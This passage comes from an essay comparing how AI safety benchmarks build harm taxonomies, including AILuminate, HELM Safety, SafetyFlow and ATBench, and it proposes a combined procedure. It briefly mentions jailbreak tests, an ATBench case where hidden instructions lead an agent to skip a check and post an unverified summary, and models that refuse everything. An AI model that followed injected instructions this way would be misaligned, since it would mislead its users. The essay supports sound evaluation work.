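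With finer categories, however, each score is based on fewer answers. If a model refuses five of the ten prompts in a SORRY-Bench category, its true refusal rate for similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. Non-consensual nudity had only one leaf category in AIR 2024. If that is still so, each model's score for it in *AIR-BENCH Live* comes from eight answers, and one changed answer can move the score by 0.125. Benchmarks therefore need to report the number of prompts beside each category score, and comparing models on a single leaf category requires far more than ten prompts.

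## Can the two approaches be combined?

Most large safety benchmarks already combine the two approaches, although their category lists rarely show it. For example, *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of conversations about images, with 15 harm categories and 55 subcategories. Its taxonomy starts from SPA-VL, an earlier image dataset whose taxonomy had already merged SALAD-Bench, several academic lists of risks, and the policies of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, and adds risks from three more resources on image safety.

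SALAD-Bench itself drew on the policies of OpenAI and Meta, so those companies' rules entered the new taxonomy twice, possibly in different versions. A reader can't tell from a category's name whether the category comes from a current rule, an old one or a dataset.

A mixed list can also have gaps that its builders don't notice. Wang and colleagues generated about 8,480 short descriptions for their subcategories and kept only images that were similar enough to at least one of them. This filter would usually have removed an image of a harm outside the list before anyone noticed that it had no category.

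### Consulting many sources and people

MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, consulted more widely than any other project here. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a small group drafted the first version of its taxonomy over ten weeks, while a larger working group commented at weekly meetings. The group reviewed more than 25 taxonomies, 50 safety datasets, 50 research and policy papers, and ten sets of community guidelines from industry. It also interviewed 12 civil society experts from outside the working group, and refined the definitions by writing prompts for them.

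The group prioritized harms that were widely recognized internationally as crimes or that posed an especially high risk to society or to individuals. This produced 13 categories.

Consulting widely makes a list less likely to omit a harm because one source overlooked it. For example, the 2024 draft included abuse involving intimate images, which few usage policies named at the time.

The draft also has rules for prompts that could fit two categories. For instance, violence against oneself goes under self-harm, and a sexual crime goes under sex-related crimes even if it is violent. These rules take little effort to write, and they settle many disputes that annotators would otherwise have to resolve one at a time.

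The draft didn't solve the problem of empty categories, since six of the 13, including privacy and elections, had no test prompts and were left for a later version. The table of definitions also has no column for sources, so a builder can't easily check whether a category still matches the policy or dataset that inspired it.

#### From 13 categories to 12

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark, which has 12 categories, each with 1,000 prompts in the official test and another 1,000 in a practice set. Three suppliers provided new prompts for every category, including those that had been empty.

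Twelve of the 13 category names survived, but some of the contents moved:

| Topic | 2024 draft | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | A separate category | Part of specialised advice |
| Non-sexual child abuse | Listed under non-violent crimes, with physical abuse counted as violent | Violent crimes |
| Cruelty to animals | Not listed | Violent crimes |
| Hacking | Not listed | Non-violent crimes |

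Twelve of the 13 categories (92%) therefore keep their names. If the changes to violent crimes, non-violent crimes and specialised advice count as changes of meaning, at most nine (69%) keep both name and meaning.

The definitions in the AILuminate paper don't explain why elections no longer have their own category. One plausible reason is that the same scoring rule now covers electoral, medical, legal and financial advice. Under that rule, an answer passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer.

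However, the merger weakens the check on election misinformation, which Vidgen and colleagues had singled out as a risk to society. Under the new rule, annotators check for a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is true, so a chatbot could give voters the wrong polling day and still pass if it included a disclaimer.

Categories with similar names can have different scoring rules. AIR-Bench also has a category for professional advice, but an answer in that category fails even if it includes a disclaimer. A builder who merged the two benchmarks' categories would have to choose one rule and rescore the answers from the other benchmark.

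Version 1.0 also sorts the categories into physical, non-physical and contextual hazards. The contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice, which may be harmless in some products. The written standard lets users leave these out where they don't apply, so it partly separates defining a category from deciding whether a product may produce that content. But according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, anyone who wants an official grade has to run every prompt, because the scoring is calibrated to the full set.

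#### One category per prompt

Vidgen and colleagues considered letting a prompt belong to several categories in later versions, but AILuminate gives each prompt exactly one. Its scoring then assumes that a bad answer has the same hazard as the prompt that produced it.

This keeps the arithmetic simple but can count a failure under the wrong category. Suppose a prompt in the defamation category asks for false rumours about someone, and the model refuses to invent any but reveals the person's home address. Annotators mark an answer as a violation if it breaks the rules of any category, so this answer would lower the model's defamation grade and leave its privacy grade unchanged.

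Version 1.1 has no category for bias either. MLCommons explains that the benchmark tests single exchanges, whereas detecting bias takes longer or repeated interactions. This explanation is only partly convincing, because AIR-Bench tests discrimination with single prompts. Even a broad consultation can leave a large gap in the list if the test format rules out a harm.

The benchmark family still had 12 hazard categories in May 2026, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. MLCommons notes that a newer test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, uses the same taxonomy and grading method. Because the categories match, a developer can see how much worse a model does on each hazard when someone is attacking it.

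### Filling a policy-based list with existing prompts

A quicker way to combine the approaches is to take the categories from policies and the prompts from datasets. SALAD-Bench did roughly this with prompts from eight public datasets, which Zeng and colleagues list.

The eight sources, which include AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and two collections from jailbreak research, had little in common. With a single outside list, researchers can compare such material without reconciling the original labels.

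But new labels can't make up for missing prompts. If no dataset contains a request to screen loan applicants, a category for automated decisions taken from a policy will stay empty. SALAD-Bench has this gap. A builder facing this gap has to write prompts or drop the category.

In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues reused whole benchmarks instead of individual prompts. They started with a taxonomy that earlier research had drawn from developers' usage policies, and settled on six risks: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. They chose five existing benchmarks that together test all six. One of them, XSTest, includes harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything can't get a perfect total score.

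This gives developers a standard set of tests, and they can compare their results with earlier work on the same benchmarks. However, the policy-based list has little influence on the total score, which is the unweighted average of the five benchmark scores. BBQ, a test of social bias, therefore makes up a fifth of the total.

The post doesn't give weights for the six risks. If each benchmark's fifth is divided equally among the risks it is listed as testing, the weights are roughly these:

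| Risk | Benchmarks that test it | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | 31% |
| Violence | 4 | 26% |
| Sexual content | 2 | 14% |
| Fraud | 2 | 12% |
| Deception | 2 | 9% |
| Harassment | 2 | 9% |

Discrimination therefore counts more than three times as much as harassment, though nothing in the policies supports this weighting. A builder could avoid this by sorting the individual prompts into the six risks and averaging the results by risk.

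Sorting the prompts would also reveal which ones fit no category. Kaiyom and colleagues list SimpleSafetyTests under sexual content and violence, but they also say that it tests for self-harm, which isn't among their six risks. The self-harm prompts therefore affect the total without having their own category. They acknowledge that their method can't show that a model is safe, because the five benchmarks don't cover all risks.

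### Revising a published framework

The MIT AI Risk Repository, the reference list that Rowe and colleagues used, was built from published classifications of AI risk using "best fit" synthesis. In this review method, the reviewer picks a published framework that roughly suits the purpose and sorts the evidence into it. The reviewer then revises the framework to account for whatever doesn't fit and sorts again.

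This is close to the review loop in SORRY-Bench, but the items are risk descriptions from the literature instead of prompts. It starts from a framework other researchers already know, so the result is easier to compare with earlier work than a list built from scratch.

The MIT team built two taxonomies, one for how a risk arises and one for its subject, because the published classifications were of two kinds that didn't map on to each other. Some covered broad causes, such as people creating a dangerous AI by mistake, while others covered narrower problems, such as misuse or poor training data.

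The choice of the first framework still matters, because a reviewer is more likely to stretch an existing category than to add one. The method is also limited to harms described in the literature, and the repository lacks some harms in the Reddit taxonomy, such as grief over AI companions.

Regular updates help cover new risks. Version 4 of the MIT AI Risk Repository added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, bringing the total to more than 1,700 coded risks (*Repository Update*, 2025). Many of these must be near-duplicates, since different frameworks often name the same risk. The repository's 24 categories would hold about 70 entries each on average, which makes them useful for checking coverage but too coarse for writing prompts.

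Each update can also be used to test the list. The share of the 200 new entries that fitted none of the existing categories would be an orphan rate on material that nobody had used to build those categories. But the entries describe risks, so a benchmark builder would still have to turn them into requests, and some risks, such as the concentration of power, may not have an obvious matching request.

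### Letting a language model do the merging

The *SafetyFlow* system automates the whole process with AI agents and produces a benchmark in four days. Its developers first prompted language models to list as many kinds of harm as possible and divide each into subcategories. The lists varied between runs and left out parts of the subject. Language models have presumably been trained on most of the published taxonomies, so these failures suggest that a builder shouldn't rely on a model's recall when the documents themselves are available.

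The developers then had an agent merge the taxonomies of SALAD-Bench, AIR-Bench and Do-Not-Answer instead, which gave the 265 fine categories mentioned earlier. The result combines both approaches, since AIR-Bench is built from policies and Do-Not-Answer is a dataset with its own risk types.

AIR-Bench alone has 314 leaf categories, so the merger must have combined or dropped at least 49 of them. This may be reasonable. The new privacy category has subcategories for types of data, such as health records and location, and merging some of AIR 2024's 72 privacy categories would be an obvious way to shorten the list. But without a record of how the old categories map to the new ones, nobody can tell whether a missing category was sensibly merged or accidentally left out.

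"Defamation" appears twice in the merged list, usually for individuals in one place and for companies in the other. A person would probably have caught the duplication, or at least given the two categories different names. The list also has a catch-all category, "Other Types of Rights".

*SafetyFlow* generates more prompts for thin categories, using a model with few safety restrictions. This solves the problem that SALAD-Bench's builders faced, but a later step partly reverses the gain. Another agent tries the prompts on a random set of models and removes any that none of the models answers harmfully. The remaining prompts are harder, which helps tell strong models apart. However, a category that current models handle well will lose most of its prompts, even if the harm is serious. If a later model got worse in that category, the benchmark might have too few prompts to show it.

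### Using several labels instead of one list

All of these projects, apart from MIT's, put each item in a single list of harms. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, argue that such lists often mix causes, behaviours and consequences, so that categories overlap. Their benchmark contains 1,000 records of AI agents using tools, of which 497 are unsafe. Each unsafe record has three labels:

- the risk source, or where the danger came from (8 options)
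- the failure mode, or what the agent did wrong (14 options)
- the harm that resulted (10 options)

In one example, hidden instructions lead an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary online. With a single list of categories, an annotator might have to choose between "prompt injection" and "misinformation". Listing sources separately from harms lets the annotator record prompt injection as the source and misinformation as the harm.

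SORRY-Bench sorts prompts by subject, while UnifiedBench sorts similar prompts by mechanism of harm. Giving each prompt a separate label for subject and mechanism would also resolve this difference, because developers could look up the results either way.

Labeling each dimension separately also keeps the list short. ATBench needs only 32 labels (8 + 14 + 10) to describe 1,120 possible combinations (8 × 14 × 10). In AIR 2024, a second label for the protected characteristic would still let a builder compare discrimination by race with discrimination by caste, without counting discrimination 60 times.

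However, coverage becomes harder to judge. With 497 unsafe records, at least 56% of the 1,120 combinations must be empty. Many of the empty ones probably make no sense, but someone has to decide which of the rest are worth testing.

More labels also leave more room for disagreement. Three annotators labelled 50 unsafe records, and their labels matched the final ones 84.7% of the time for the source, 67.3% for the failure mode and 84.7% for the harm. If mistakes on the three labels were independent, an annotator would get all three right for only about 48% of the records:

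0.847 × 0.673 × 0.847 ≈ 0.48

In a separate check of the full benchmark, Li and colleagues corrected at least one of these labels in 129 unsafe records, about a quarter of the total. Models can't do this work yet, since the best one tested identified the failure mode in 16.5% of cases.

The annotators could choose only one option per label, so ATBench still has a smaller version of AILuminate's problem. If an agent's mistake both leaks private data and costs the user money, ATBench records only one of the two harms.

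These three labels also do not suit a refusal benchmark. The danger there nearly always comes from the user's request, so the first label would be the same for almost every prompt. Labeling what the user asks for and the harm it could do would be more useful.

### A combined procedure

The procedure below takes parts from several of these projects. It is a synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

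1. **Collect prompts and policy clauses separately.** Remove copied prompts, and record where each prompt and clause came from. Set two datasets aside without reading them.
2. **Write fine categories from both collections.** Define each by the act a user asks for and the harm it could cause. Add a rule for prompts that could also fit a neighbouring category. Details such as the type of data or the victim's religion become extra labels, not categories.
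3. **Link the categories to the clauses in a separate table.** Give each link a start date and, when the rule ends, an end date. A category needs no link to stay on the list.
4. **Sort the first held-out dataset and review the orphans.** Revise the categories where necessary, then stop making changes.
5. **Sort the second held-out dataset and publish its orphan rate.** List prompts in catch-all categories separately.
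6. **Write new prompts for empty and thin categories.** Mark them as new, and give every category a permanent identifier.

Here is how three invented categories might look if the builder wants 20 prompts in each:

| Category | Act | Harm | Extra label | Pooled prompts used | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated loan decisions | Approving or rejecting an applicant without human review | Unfair loss of access to credit | Protected characteristic | 0 | 20 |
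| Fake charity appeals | Asking for donations to a charity that doesn't exist | Financial loss to donors | Medium, such as email | 14 | 6 |
| Exposing a home address | Finding where a private person lives | Stalking or assault | Type of data | 20 | 0 |

The first category comes from policies because the pooled datasets have no prompts for it. In the table of links, it would have one row for OpenAI's October 2025 policy, which restricts automated credit decisions, and another for the EU's rules on credit scoring, which apply from December 2027. If either rule changes, the builder edits its row without changing the category or its 20 prompts.

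#### Reviewing the held-out prompts

Step 4 changes the categories to fit the first held-out dataset, so the published orphan rate has to come from the second.

Reviewers should be able to add a new category on the basis of one clearly harmful prompt, since requiring a minimum number of prompts would exclude rare harms. If they decide that a prompt is harmless or outside the benchmark's scope, they should record that decision so that others can dispute it.

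The reviewers also need to check some of the prompts that did receive a category, which Xie and colleagues didn't do for SORRY-Bench. If 10% of the prompts in a large category don't belong there, a random sample of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance.

#### Comparing old and new prompts

New prompts may be easier or harder than old ones, which could distort comparisons between categories. If a model refuses 90% of the requests about home addresses but only 60% of those about loans, the difference may come from the topic or from better-written loan prompts.

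The builder can check this by writing extra prompts for categories that already have enough. If the model refuses 90% of the old prompts about home addresses but only 70% of the new ones, the style of the new prompts probably accounts for much of the gap between the two topics. The extra prompts can stay out of the main score.

#### What the procedure leaves unsolved

Harms that appear in no dataset or policy will still be missing from the taxonomy, unless the held-out prompts happen to include them. Adding user complaints or incident reports as a third collection in step 1 would help identify some of these harms.

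The builder also has to choose weights. Extra labels stop a topic from gaining weight through crossed categories, but fraud could still outweigh self-harm if the builder splits fraud into ten acts and self-harm into two. It would be sensible to fix the weights of the broad groups before counting the categories inside them.

Finally, annotators may disagree about the act or the harm. The ATBench annotators agreed fairly well on harms but much less on what the agent had done wrong. The act should be easier to identify in a refusal benchmark, because the user usually states it in the request. A builder would still need to measure agreement on a few hundred prompts before relying on this assumption.
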